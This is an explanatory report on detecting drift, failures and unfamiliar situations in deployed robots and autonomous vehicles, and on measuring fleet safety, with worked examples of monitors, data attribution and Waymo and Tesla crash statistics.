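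In one test, a small simulated car lost five of its 21 laser distance readings. The monitor detected 56% of upcoming violations with the adaptive allowance alone and 94% with the extra forecasters, but the share of alarms that were correct fell from 92% to 76%. These simulations gave the monitor the exact positions of the car and all obstacles. A kitchen robot would have to estimate a toddler's position from its cameras, and the same changes might make those estimates worse.

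### Wear that leaves no trace

Jadhav and colleagues simulated an episode in which a robot with worn gripper fingers failed. The score from a monitor whose settings were fixed before release peaked at 0.71, just below its threshold of 0.73. They chose the episode as an illustration, not as a typical case.

Motor data should reveal more about wear than camera images do, but the operator cannot just run a cumulative-sum test on the raw signals. *Geometric Attractor Monitoring* (2026), a study of industrial robots, explains that these signals change sharply whenever a robot switches movements, and each switch can cause a false alarm. Outlier detectors also mistake rare but normal operations for faults. For the dishwasher robot, it would be safer to reduce each episode to a number that can be compared across episodes, such as the average motor current while the gripper holds a standard mug.

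Sometimes the existing data contain no evidence of a change. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (2026) defines a change as dormant if the current policy would produce exactly the same data with or without it. Suppose a shoulder joint wears out, but the robot only loads the lower rack and doesn't need that joint to do so. No statistical test on its episodes can detect the wear, which becomes a problem when the owner asks the robot to put glasses in a high cupboard. The operator can find such faults only with deliberate tests, for example by having the robot move every joint through its full range once a week.

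### Finding out what changed

After an alarm, the operator needs to know the cause, because different causes need different fixes. *Physical AI* (2026), an overview of the field, contrasts a loose camera mount, which needs repair and recalibration, with repeated failure on a new shape of bottle cap, which may justify new demonstrations. To help distinguish such cases, it recommends that the operating record include the observation, the intended action, the measured response, the hardware and software versions, any intervention and the verified outcome. An engineer can then compare the intended and measured movements and see, for example, that the gripper closed as commanded but the glass still slipped.

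In *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024) run several recency tests at once on different parts of the system. For the taxiing aircraft, one test used the camera images and another used the estimated distance and angle from the runway's centre line. Camera noise mainly changes the images, while a new airport also changes the aircraft's path and therefore the estimates. Since one change can eventually set off both tests, the diagnosis depends on which alarm comes first. Camera noise set off the image test after about 15 episodes and the estimate test after about 26. A new airport set off the estimate test first, after about 16 episodes, and the image test after about 23.

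The team then measured how much the right diagnosis helps. Before the changes, the aircraft's average squared error in estimating its position and heading was 0.17. The table shows the error after each change and each response.

| Change | No response | Retrain on all data equally | Replace the camera | Retrain mainly on recent data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera noise | 0.885 | 0.549 | 0.175 | 0.428 |
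| New airport | 0.771 | 0.430 | 0.759 | 0.225 |

Replacing the camera almost completely fixed the first problem but barely helped with the second. In a longer simulation with a change every 100 steps on average, the monitored aircraft never crashed. Scheduled maintenance every 100 steps led to an average of 5.6 crashes over about 1,000 steps. Doubling the maintenance frequency gave a lower average error than monitoring but still led to an average of 3.8 crashes, because some changes caused a crash before the next scheduled maintenance.

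The tests also separated the two kinds of change on the floating robot, with average delays of 23 episodes for camera noise and 18 for a new starting position. But Hindy and colleagues designed their tests for the causes they later introduced. A third cause, dimmer or brighter images, set off the image test first in 11% of trials, even though they had added a brightness test. An unexpected cause would set off whichever test it affected first. *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (2026) allows for unexpected causes. It estimates known properties, such as a motor's characteristics, and separately uses errors in predicting the robot's next state to detect disturbances that its model doesn't include.

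### Tracing failures to the training data

If the hardware is sound, the cause may lie in the demonstrations used for training. Agia uses influence functions to trace a robot's failures to individual demonstrations. Influence functions estimate, without retraining, how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more.

The method, called CUPID, starts with a set of episodes labeled as successes or failures. For each action in an episode, it estimates how much each demonstration made that action more likely. It averages these estimates over the episode and multiplies the result by +1 for a success or −1 for a failure. A demonstration's score is the average of these signed values over all episodes. If the estimates for a demonstration of gripping plates by the rim average 6 in a failed episode and 2 in a successful one, its score is (−6 + 2)/2 = −2. Developers can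 remove the demonstrations with the lowest scores and retrain.

In one experiment, a real robot arm had to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle. Two thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin and the rest picked it up first. After training, the researchers redistributed the weight inside the bin, a change the robot could not see. The policy always slid the bin, and it now failed every time. From 25 labelled episodes, CUPID identified the sliding demonstrations as the main influence on the failures. Policies retrained on the demonstrations it selected succeeded in 84% to 88% of 25 attempts.

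In another experiment, the robot had to pull a book from a shelf, horizontally or vertically depending on whether another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, horizontal pulls happened to be more common against a white background. The policy learned this misleading link and succeeded in only 44% of attempts against that background. Retraining on the data CUPID selected raised this to 84%. A competing method, which compared images from failed and successful episodes, attributed the failures to the stacked book instead of the background.

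CUPID's rankings settled after 25 to 50 episodes on two simulated tasks and 50 to 100 on a harder one. If a home robot fails in 5% of episodes, 100 random episodes would contain only about five failures, so the operator might need more episodes.

CUPID scores demonstrations even when the cause of a failure is physical. The sliding demonstrations were fine until the weight in the bin moved, and retraining avoided the problem without identifying its cause. If the dishwasher robot's glasses slip because its gripper pads are worn, CUPID could lead the developers to discard good demonstrations when the robot only needs new pads.

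## How are situations found that nobody tested?

Tests for gradual change need many episodes, but an unexpected situation may come up once and not return for a year. To catch it, a monitor needs general knowledge of what belongs where, or a list of the conditions in which the robot is allowed to operate. Records of many episodes are still useful because they show how often to expect something new.

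An unexpected situation can be as ordinary as a full rubbish bin. On 2 and 3 November 2026, six robots from the Chinese company AgiBot worked for 24 hours in a Shanghai convenience store while it was open to customers. They completed 1,730 tasks, according to TechSpot's *Six humanoid robots worked a 24-hour shift at a convenience store* (2026), but two of the six failed the assessment. One was the cleaning robot, which came across a full bin during the night, left its route and ended up outside the shop. In People's Daily Online's *エンボディドAIロボットが上海のコンビニで「試験勤務」* (2026), an AgiBot executive explains that a shop is a more open environment than a factory because it has many products and its customers want different things. TechSpot notes that the report on the trial does not specify whether the robots needed human help, so the task count is weak evidence of how well they coped with surprises.

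### Familiar objects in the wrong place

A strange situation can produce an ordinary-looking image. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes Tesla cars whose driving software disengaged behind a lorry carrying traffic lights, or braked for a stop sign on a billboard. The software recognised the objects correctly but treated them as real signals. The paper calls such cases semantic anomalies, meaning unusual combinations of familiar things. For the dishwasher robot, an example would be a birthday cake on a plate next to the dirty dishes. Closed lanes and police hand signals have caused similar trouble for robotaxis.

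Novelty scores that compare features with the training data are poorly suited to finding semantic anomalies. In simulated driving tests by Elhafsi and colleagues, two conventional detectors of out-of-distribution inputs caught 30% and 48% of these anomalies, while the team's own monitor caught 92%. Twice a second, an object detector turned the camera image into a list of phrases describing each object and its location, such as a traffic light on a truck. A large language model (LLM) then reasoned through the list to judge whether anything on it could cause the car to make a driving error.

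That monitor also raised a false alarm in 22% of normal checks, or roughly one every two seconds of ordinary driving. At working traffic lights, the false alarm rate was 46%. The scoring also favoured detection, because a single alarm while the anomaly was in view counted as a success. Most errors came from the object detector, which sometimes mistook a real stop sign for a picture of one. When the team gave the LLM correct descriptions instead, it caught all 50 anomalies, and false alarms fell to 8%.

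A test closer to kitchen work used a simulated robot arm, which had to put blocks into bowls with one extra object on the table. The LLM flagged 86% of the objects that resembled a block or a bowl, such as a spatula with a square purple head, and 16% of those that didn't. But it was much less useful for predicting failure. The policy failed in about 30% of episodes even with nothing extra on the table, sometimes by reaching repeatedly for an empty spot, and the LLM couldn't predict such failures from a description of the objects.

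### What the robot does while it waits

LLMs that reason at length are slow, so Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues run a quick check first (*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, 2024). The check converts the description of the scene into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finds the most similar embedding from the robot's past. If the best match is poor, the check raises an alarm and the LLM assesses whether the anomaly matters. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) applies the same kind of check to ships, where a highest similarity below 0.76 triggers the alarm (1 is a perfect match).

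In simulated driving, the best quick check caught 95% of anomalies with 5% false alarms when given correct object lists. GPT-4, given the same kind of list, caught 74% with 19% false alarms. In a test with a real drone, a keyboard on the ground set off the quick check, and the LLM correctly let the drone land.

The drone must also stay safe until the LLM answers. Sinha and colleagues' controller plans a path to each emergency landing place, and all the paths share the same first stretch, so every option stays open during the wait. The drone reached the place the LLM chose in all 500 simulated scenarios, while a planner that ignored the delay did so in 23%. The simulation assumed an answer within 1.5 seconds, but GPT-3.5 took 3.1 seconds on average and GPT-4 took 18.9, measured from the drone's computer. A drone can wait that long only if it has room to hover.

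The quick check can also raise false alarms in places that are new but safe. A version that used image embeddings directly had a false alarm rate of 5% when its stored images included the test streets, and 57% when they didn't. A home robot with this kind of check might raise frequent false alarms during its first days in a new kitchen.

### Faster judgements, and judgements of the action

Newer work tries to make the judgement faster. In *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?*, Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues (2025) simply asked GPT-5 whether a driving scene was anomalous. It caught 77% of the anomalies but took 28.7 seconds per image. They then trained a small open VLM on about 4,000 labelled images that people had reviewed. In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) used a small VLM on video without such training.

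*Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that checks the car's action instead of the scene. A vision-language model (VLM) is given the video without its last 2.5 seconds and predicts whether the car should continue, slow, stop or wait. The monitor then compares the prediction with what the car did. If the car drives normally past a stop sign pictured on a billboard, the monitor raises no alarm, though one that checked only the scene would flag the billboard.

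| Monitor | Tested on | Anomalies caught | False alarms | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check of Sinha and colleagues | Simulated driving | 95% | 5% | 0.3 s |
| Trained VLM of Brusnicki and colleagues | Real driving images | 91% | about 3% | 0.08 s |
| VLM of Runwal and colleagues | Hazard-perception test videos | 77% | 47% | 0.5 s |
| Action check of Adejumo and colleagues | Generated videos | 77% | 12% | 47 s |

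The trained VLM looks best, but its training and test images came from the same collection, in which people and models had marked 61% of the reviewed images as anomalous. It learned what had been labelled an anomaly in that collection. The test doesn't show whether it would recognise a kind of anomaly missing from the collection, which is what an operator cares about here.

Runwal and colleagues also found that one compressed model caught only 7 of 66 hazards in video, although it had worked about as well as a less compressed version on still images. Its overall accuracy rose from 60% to 69% because it labelled nearly every clip normal, and most clips were. The researchers advise against using their monitor as the only safety layer.

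The action check is also uneven. A closely related version, the one timed in the table, caught 65 of 70 needless reactions. It caught only 19 of 40 cases in which the car ignored a real hazard, such as a fire hose across the road, which is usually the more dangerous error.

For robot arms, *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) uses a vision-language model (VLM) to dismiss alarms about harmless unusual events, such as someone walking past in the background. This reduced false alarms but led to a few missed failures.

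### The conditions on the list

A more traditional approach is to declare in advance where the robot may work. Engineers of automated vehicles call these limits the operational design domain. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives the standard definition as the conditions under which a system is "specifically designed to function", including places, times of day and features of the road. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) extends the idea to farm machines.

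*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) sets out the check for automated trucks. Software classifies each condition and compares it with the permitted values. If a condition falls outside those values, the truck must reach a minimal risk condition, for example by stopping in a safe place. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes monitors that restrict what a vehicle does as it nears a limit, before crossing it.

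Here is an invented check for the dishwasher robot:

| Condition | Permitted | Measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light on the worktop | At least 100 lux | 140 lux | Inside |
| Nearest person | At least 1 m away | 2.5 m | Inside |
| Object to load | Plate, bowl, mug, glass or cutlery | Plate | Inside |
| Cake on the plate | Not listed | Not measured | No check |

The robot passes every check on the list of operating conditions and loads the cake. Its developers could add a check for food, but the list still wouldn't cover a ring left in a mug. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) explains why the list stays incomplete: developers often use machine learning precisely because they cannot write down the full operating conditions. The limits on the list may also not match the limits of the training data closely. For example, a policy could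 work well at 90 lux and fail at 140 on glossy plates.

Limits on what the robot may do help more with situations nobody listed, because they work whatever the cause. A check that the AgiBot cleaning robot was still inside the shop could have stopped it at the door, even if no monitor flagged the full bin as a problem.

### Instructions that nobody tried

People also create untested situations by giving robots new instructions. *OGAM* (Darwish, Yin and colleagues, 2026) systematically tested four VLAs in a simulated kitchen. All four completed the benchmark's ten instructions. When those instructions were reworded in 130 ways without changing the task, the success rate was 48% for OpenVLA, 81% for UniVLA, 88% for OpenVLA-OFT and 92% for π0.5.

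For new tasks, the team used combinatorial testing, which covers every pair of choices instead of every full combination. Suppose the dishwasher robot has three actions, four objects and four destinations. That makes 48 possible instructions, but 16 are enough to cover every action-object, action-destination and object-destination pair. Those 16 could still miss a fault that occurs only with one particular combination of all three. In the simulated kitchen, the method cut 234 candidates to 90, and the team then removed three that were already in the benchmark, leaving 87.

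An LLM classed 24 of the 87 new instructions as feasible, and none of the four VLAs completed any of them. OpenVLA carried out or visibly attempted one of its trained tasks in 43 of the 87 episodes, whatever the instruction. In 13 episodes it created a hazard that nobody had asked for, for example by knocking over a wine bottle or leaving a stove on. These policies had been fine-tuned for a small benchmark with fixed object positions, so a product trained on more varied requests should do better. Still, the 92% success rate on reworded instructions did not predict the failure on new ones.

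### Comparing a run with one that worked

The OGAM monitor tracks which objects influence the policy's actions. At each prediction, it calculates how much each part of the image contributed to the chosen action and adds up the contributions by object. It then groups these totals into four shares: the objects named in the instruction, the strongest competing object, all other objects, and the gripper. These shares mean the same thing in every task, so the monitor can compare episodes with different objects.

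During an episode, the monitor compares the shares with those from a successful run. Two successful runs may differ in speed, so it uses dynamic time warping, which can match one moment in one run to several in the other but keeps the moments in order. Suppose the share of the named objects was 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8 in the successful run, and is 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8 in a slower one. Comparing the first three moments directly gives a difference of 0 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. With warping, both 0.2s in the slower run match the single 0.2 in the successful run, and the difference is zero.

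The monitor computes two scores from this. The on-track score rises when the episode stops resembling any opening part of the successful run. The completion score stays high until the whole sequence has appeared, so it can detect a robot that stalls at the start without departing from the successful run. If either score stays above its threshold for three seconds, the monitor stops the robot. The thresholds are set using successful episodes, with a target of 5% false stops, but Darwish and colleagues do not claim a guarantee for new episodes.

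On the reworded instructions, the monitor stopped 87% to 100% of failing episodes, depending on the VLA, and 3% to 5% of successful ones. The median stop came 5 to 12 seconds into an episode, against a limit of 20 seconds. Most of the failures it missed were physical ones, where the policy attended to the right object but failed to grip it. The monitor was not compared with a plain timer, and the completion score could partly act as one.

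These detection rates apply to known tasks with reworded instructions. Every episode with the 87 new instructions failed, so there were no successful runs to compare with. The monitor reportedly rejected all 87, but this does not show whether it would let a robot finish a new task that was going well.

### How much is still unseen?

An operator cannot list the situations it has never met, but it can estimate how often they will occur. The method comes from the statisticians I. J. Good and Alan Turing. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) explains it with an urn of coloured balls: after drawing some, what is the chance that the next has a new colour? If *n* is the number of draws and *f*₁ the number of colours drawn exactly once, then

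chance of a new type ≈ *f*₁ / *n*

Suppose a fleet has recorded 400 unusual events, and 30 of them are of types seen only once. The next unusual event then has about a 30/400 = 7.5% chance of being a new type. This estimate comes from removing each event in turn and checking whether its type appears among the other 399, which it doesn't for exactly 30 of the 400.

According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the average squared error of this estimate is at most about 0.61/*n* for *n* events. With 400 events, the typical error is up to four percentage points, so the true chance could easily be 4% or 11%.

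If the 400 events came from 20,000 episodes, a new type appears in about 0.15% of episodes. A household that runs the robot once a day would see a new type about every two years. A fleet of 1,000 such robots would encounter one or two new types every day, at least until more types have been recorded.

The estimate assumes that the next event comes from the same mix as the last 400. That assumption fails when the robots enter a new city. If half of the unusual events there involve a kind of drying rack that no earlier home had, the chance that the next event is of a new type is at least 50%, and the old records don't show this.

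The estimate can be too low even for a new home in the same city, because events cluster by home. Suppose 50 of the 400 events belong to types that occurred several times but only in one home, such as a cat that sleeps in the lower rack. These events aren't counted as seen once, but they would have been new in any other home. A better estimate for the next home counts all events whose type occurred in only one home, which gives (30 + 50)/400 = 20%. This still assumes that the new home resembles the old ones.

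The result also depends on how people sort events into types. The estimate is 0% if "something went wrong" is the only type and 100% if every event is its own type. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) demonstrate this with motion-sensor recordings of people's activities. They divided the same data into 14 activities, then into 44 states by adding the sensor's tilt, then into 78 by adding the intensity of movement. The estimated share of use with too few examples rose each time. With a still finer division, about 95% of use fell into states with fewer than five examples.

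A company could therefore lower its estimate just by merging types. One sensible rule is to put two events in the same type only if the same fix would work for both, and to settle the types before counting. The full bin in Shanghai could count as "bin full" or as "robot left its area", which need different fixes.

The 400 events also include only those that a person or a monitor noticed. If a monitor misses a quarter of semantic anomalies and the missed ones are mostly of unfamiliar kinds, the true chance of meeting something new is higher than the formula gives.

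## Which measurements show that a fleet is becoming unsafe?

A robot can complete its task and still hurt someone, so an operator has to measure harm as well as task success. A lagging measure counts harm that has already happened, such as injuries, crashes and broken property. A leading measure counts events or conditions that tend to come before harm, such as near misses or work outside the approved conditions. The operator wants to prevent injuries, but a fleet produces few of them. Leading events are common enough to show a change within weeks, but they are useful only if they rise when the risk of injury rises.

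| Measure | What it captures | How it can mislead | Evidence of a link to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injuries | Harm to people | Too few for a trend; many go unreported | Direct |
| Crashes and damage | Collisions, breakages, a humanoid's falls | Operators define a crash differently | Strong for hard impacts, weak for scrapes |
| Near misses | An arm passing close to a face | Depends on what counts as close | Mostly from road traffic |
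| Hard braking, sudden stops | Late reactions | The stop may have prevented an injury | Mostly from road traffic |
| Contact force | How hard a robot hits or presses | Ignores a knife in the gripper | Pain tests on volunteers |
| Rule violations | Speeding, entering a closed zone | Many are harmless | Varies by rule |
| Interventions | Moments when a person expected trouble | Fall when people pay less attention | Indirect |
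| Time outside approved conditions | Use that nobody tested | The robot may cope well | Indirect |

For robot arms, contact force has the clearest link to harm. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for arms that work beside people, limits the force on each part of the body, for example 140 newtons when an arm presses on a hand. The limits come from tests of when adult volunteers began to feel pain, so they are a weaker guide for a home robot near a toddler.

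Operators of humanoids should also count falls, because cutting the power can topple a humanoid onto the person beside it. *What "Safe Robot" Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) cites a projection of about 82,000 humanoids shipped in 2026, compared with 2,500 in 2024. As fleets grow, the number of falls could rise even if each robot fell less often, so operators should divide falls by hours worked.

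### How long without an accident is long enough?

If each trial causes harm with probability *p*, the chance of *n* trials without harm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or about *e*^(−*np*). This falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. After *n* trials without harm, the operator can therefore be 95% confident that the harm rate is below 3/*n*.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this rule to driverless cars. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so to show that it is no deadlier, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million). One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

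Suppose a company wants to show that its robot arm injures someone no more than once in 100,000 hours. The company needs 300,000 hours without an injury, which takes 150 years with one arm working 2,000 hours a year, or 18 months with 100 arms. An arm whose true rate is exactly one injury in 100,000 hours would pass this test only 5% of the time.

It is also hard to notice when the arms become less safe. At that rate, the 100 arms cause an average of two injuries a year. An update that doubled the rate would raise the average to four, but even without the update there is a 14% chance of four or more injuries in a year.

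Frequent errors take far less data to measure than rare ones. Rachman and colleagues point out that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and gets 99% of them right still makes 100 mistakes a day. A run of 300 movements without a mistake is enough to support the 99% figure. Showing that at most one movement in a million is harmful takes three million movements without a harmful one, or 300 days of work for this robot.

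Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) Supervised steers and brakes while a human driver watches. According to EV Wire (2026), it had no highway collisions in 26.0 million miles in five European countries, while Teslas driven by hand had 88 in 266.8 million miles. By the rule of three, the system's collision rate is below 0.12 per million miles with 95% confidence, compared with 0.33 for manual driving. This is good evidence of fewer collisions, although drivers chose when to use the system. But the same 26.0 million miles can show only that the death rate is below 11.5 per 100 million miles, and that limit is more than ten times the US death rate.

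### What 271 million driverless miles show

Waymo's robotaxis have driven far enough for a direct comparison of injuries with human drivers. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. It compares the crashes it reports to the US regulator with police records of human drivers' crashes in the same areas, giving more weight to the places where its cars drive most. The comparison includes crashes that other drivers caused.

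| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The counts follow from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals use the exact Poisson method, which is standard for rare events, and treat the human rate as known.

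According to Waymo's summary, a peer-reviewed paper by its researchers found similar results after 56.7 million miles, including 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo's cars are newer than most people's, which could explain part of the advantage. But a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which Waymo also cites, found 90% fewer injury claims than for human-driven cars of model years 2018 to 2021, and 92% fewer than for human-driven cars of all ages.

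Waymo had 88 rear-end collisions with injuries, compared with 169 expected from human drivers, a reduction of 48%. The overall reduction of 82% is therefore a poor guide to this type of crash, which makes up almost half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes.

The comparison with human drivers has several weaknesses. Waymo adjusts the human injury rate upward because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. The company leaves a crash out of the serious-injury count if it cannot get the police report in time, so the count of three may be too low. The cars also drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The human figures include drunk and distracted drivers, so a lower injury rate does not show that Waymo is safer than a sober, attentive person. Correcting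 for these problems could reduce Waymo's measured advantage but seems unlikely to eliminate it.

Critics can also make the robotaxis look worse than they are by comparing crashed vehicles with crashes. Waymo counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so the fair comparison is with crashed human-driven vehicles per mile. Because an average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, using the number of human crashes instead would nearly halve the human rate.

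Waymo has driven about 275 million miles, the distance given by Kalra and Paddock, but says this is still too few to test for a difference in fatal crashes. Kalra and Paddock's figure applies only to a fleet without any deaths, and the right comparison for Waymo is the death rate on the city streets where it drives.

These figures are averages since release, so they respond slowly to recent changes. If Waymo's injury-crash rate had been 0.67 per million miles for 220 million miles and then doubled for the next 50 million, the reduction over all 270 million miles would fall only from 82% to 79%. Figures for recent miles show a change sooner but are based on fewer crashes. In Atlanta, Waymo (2026) reported 94% fewer airbag crashes after 5.4 million miles and 92% fewer after 8.6 million, a difference that reflects a total of about two crashes instead of one.

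Crash rates are less certain for fleets that have driven fewer miles. Tesla's robotaxis had 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles (Fortune, 2026), or one every 57,000 miles, with a 95% interval from one every 34,000 miles to one every 105,000. Many such crash reports involve minor contact, so this rate is not comparable with Waymo's injury figures.

### When the work changes

A fleet's accident rate can rise because the robots have started doing riskier tasks. Suppose home robots cause one accident per 10,000 times they wipe a counter and ten per 10,000 times they put away knives. If putting away knives goes from 10% to 30% of these tasks, the overall rate rises from 1.9 to 3.7 per 10,000, even though the robots have not become worse at either task. A shift towards safer tasks could likewise hide a decline in how safely the robots do each one.

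Real data from FSD show this effect. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard supporting an application for approval in Europe, lists FSD's miles and collisions in North America for January to October in both 2024 and 2025. A major collision is one in which an airbag or similar restraint deploys.

| Type of road | Share of miles, 2024 | Share of miles, 2025 | Major collisions per million miles, 2024 | Major collisions per million miles, 2025 |
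|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 68.3% | 63.1% | 0.101 | 0.118 |
| Arterial | 9.8% | 10.5% | 0.241 | 0.144 |
| Urban collector | 18.7% | 22.1% | 0.672 | 0.383 |
| Local access | 3.2% | 4.3% | 1.039 | 0.597 |
| All roads | 100% | 100% | 0.251 | 0.200 |

The overall collision rate fell by 20% from 2024 to 2025, even though drivers used FSD more on city streets, where collisions are more common. If the rate on each type of road had stayed the same, this shift would have raised the overall rate by 12%. Applying the 2025 rates to the 2024 mix of roads gives a fall of 26%, so the overall figure understates the improvement.

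The highway collision rate rose by 17%, but with only 29 collisions in 2024, the data are consistent with anything from a 21% fall to a 75% rise. Tesla's table shows almost the same rate in both years for manually driven cars with modern safety features (0.215 and 0.213), although Tesla argues that highway collisions rose for manual driving too.

The mix of roads also affects comparisons with human drivers. In 2025, FSD had 61% fewer major collisions per mile than manually driven Teslas with modern safety features. With the same mix of roads, the gap shrinks to 48%. This comparison still does not account for weather, traffic or time of day, and Tesla warns against reading it as cause and effect.

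Tesla's public claims used a much weaker comparison. Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025) reports one major collision per 5.1 million miles with FSD, against one per 0.7 million for the average American vehicle, a sevenfold difference. Senator Markey's office (2026) objects that Tesla compared its own crashes in which an airbag deployed with national crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, many of which are milder. The American fleet is also much older than Tesla's. Tesla acknowledges that its estimate of the national average rests on assumptions that could skew it either way.

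### Do more city miles explain the crashes of 2026?

*Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) puts the number of reported crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems in July 2026 at 236, a record. Four were fatal. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, from the newsletter Motorhead (2026), compares the regulator's data for January to September 2026 with the same months of 2025. Crashes in which airbags deployed rose by 186% off the highway, to 414, and by 160% on highways, to 536. Over roughly the same period, the share of FSD miles driven in cities rose from 36% to 42%, according to Tesla's reports.

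That shift explains very little of the increase. At Tesla's 2025 collision rates, moving from 36% to 42% city driving would raise crashes per mile by about 7%, while the number of airbag crashes rose by 171%. The mix of roads also cannot explain why highway crashes more than doubled.

Most of the increase could come from more driving. Given the same shift to city streets, total miles would have to grow about 2.5-fold to keep the city crash rate level and about 2.9-fold to keep the highway rate level. Both rates rose if miles grew less than 2.5-fold and fell if they grew more than 2.9-fold. Electrek reports that daily FSD miles rose from 14 million at the start of 2026 to about 29 million in late April, so growth on this scale is possible.

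The public data do not settle whether FSD has become less safe. The regulator does not collect mileage, and its crash counts include Tesla's older Autopilot system. Senator Markey's office points out that the regulator also counts a crash if the system was on within the 30 seconds beforehand, while Tesla's own limit is five seconds. Motorhead concludes that FSD has become less safe and says that miles per collision also fell in Tesla's own reports. The changing mix could explain a fall of about 6%, but not a much larger one.

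### Do fewer near misses mean fewer crashes?

Leading measures, such as automatic emergency braking activations, can be informative much sooner than collision counts. In Europe, Tesla's test drivers covered 54,000 miles on local roads with FSD, and automatic emergency braking activated 37 times. At the North American rate, the same distance would produce about 0.03 major collisions. FSD's braking rate was 683 activations per million miles, with an interval from 481 to 941, compared with 654 for manual driving. This is enough to show that FSD was not much better than manual driving there on this measure.

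But fewer emergency stops do not necessarily mean proportionally fewer crashes. Tesla's North American data allow a comparison of the two on each type of road. Both columns compare FSD with manual driving in Teslas that have modern safety features.

| Type of road | Fewer emergency-braking activations | Fewer major collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Highway | 73% | 45% |
| Arterial | 80% | 69% |
| Urban collector | 81% | 50% |
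| Local access | 84% | 40% |

On local roads, FSD had the largest reduction in emergency braking but the smallest in major collisions. One possible reason is that the software keeps a larger distance from the car in front, which prevents emergency stops but does little to prevent collisions with cars coming from the side. Tesla cites road studies that link hard braking and cornering to crashes, but those studies mostly concern human drivers, and the link could be weaker for software that drives differently.

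If developers train a home robot to move its arm more smoothly, it will make fewer sudden stops but may still fail to notice a child's hand. Operators should therefore check the measures they use to predict harm, such as sudden stops, against actual injuries or damage, and repeat the check after a major update.

### Why interventions fall

Interventions become rarer when the robots improve, but also when the people watching them step in less. Suppose the dishwasher robots get into 20 dangerous situations per 1,000 episodes and their owners stop 90% of them. That makes 18 interventions and two dangerous situations that nobody stops. A year later, the number of interventions has halved. This could have happened in two ways:

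| | Dangerous situations | Share that owners stop | Interventions | Not stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20 | 90% | 18 | 2 |
| Robot improves | 10 | 90% | 9 | 1 |
| Owners pay less attention | 20 | 45% | 9 | 11 |

The intervention rate is the same in both cases, but the robot is eleven times as dangerous in one as in the other. Owners will probably pay less attention as they come to trust a robot, so this is a realistic risk even when the robot is also improving.

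Reviewing a random sample of episodes, as described earlier for those without alarms, can distinguish these cases. In 1,000 episodes without interventions, reviewers would find about one dangerous situation if the robot had improved and about 11 if the owners had become less attentive.

Tesla treats less frequent driver takeovers (disengagements) as a sign that FSD is becoming safer. This is plausible off the highway, where major collisions per mile fell by 41% over the same period. If drivers had only become less attentive, collisions should have risen. On highways, the collision data are too uncertain to support the same conclusion. Both collision rates measure the software and the driver together, so neither shows how safe FSD would be without supervision.

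### Turning assumptions into measurements

Collecting all these measures doesn't tell an operator which results should prompt action. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles and other products, addresses this with safety performance indicators. The standard requires a safety case, which it defines as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" (quoted in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, 2021). Each indicator belongs to one claim in that argument and compares a measurement with a threshold. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false.

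Here are some invented indicators for the dishwasher robot:

| Claim in the safety argument | Measurement | The claim is false if |
|---|---|---|
| The robot works only in good light | Share of working time below 100 lux | It exceeds 1% |
| The arm stops quickly | Stopping time in a weekly test | Any stop takes over 0.3 seconds |
| Remote operators answer alarms promptly | Waiting time for each alarm | More than 5% wait over 20 seconds |
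| The robot rarely presses hard on people | Contacts above the force limit | There is more than one per 10,000 hours |

The number of dishes loaded per hour would not be a safety performance indicator, because no safety claim depends on it. Slow responses to alarms would show that the safety argument is flawed even if nobody has been hurt, and the company could then add staff or limit what the robot does before anyone is. Such indicators also require much less data than the injury rate. A single slow stop would disprove the claim about stopping time, whereas showing that injuries are rare takes hundreds of thousands of hours of operation.

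The indicators, like a list of operating conditions, cover only what the developers thought of. The company also chooses the thresholds, since UL states that the standard sets no pass/fail criteria and no acceptable level of risk. A company that allows 20% of alarms to go unanswered for over 20 seconds could report no violations even if robots were holding slipping glasses during that time.

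## Which measurements show that a robot treats some people worse?

A fleet's average can hide poor service to one group of people, so an operator has to calculate the same measurement separately for each group. The right measurement depends on what the robot does to people.

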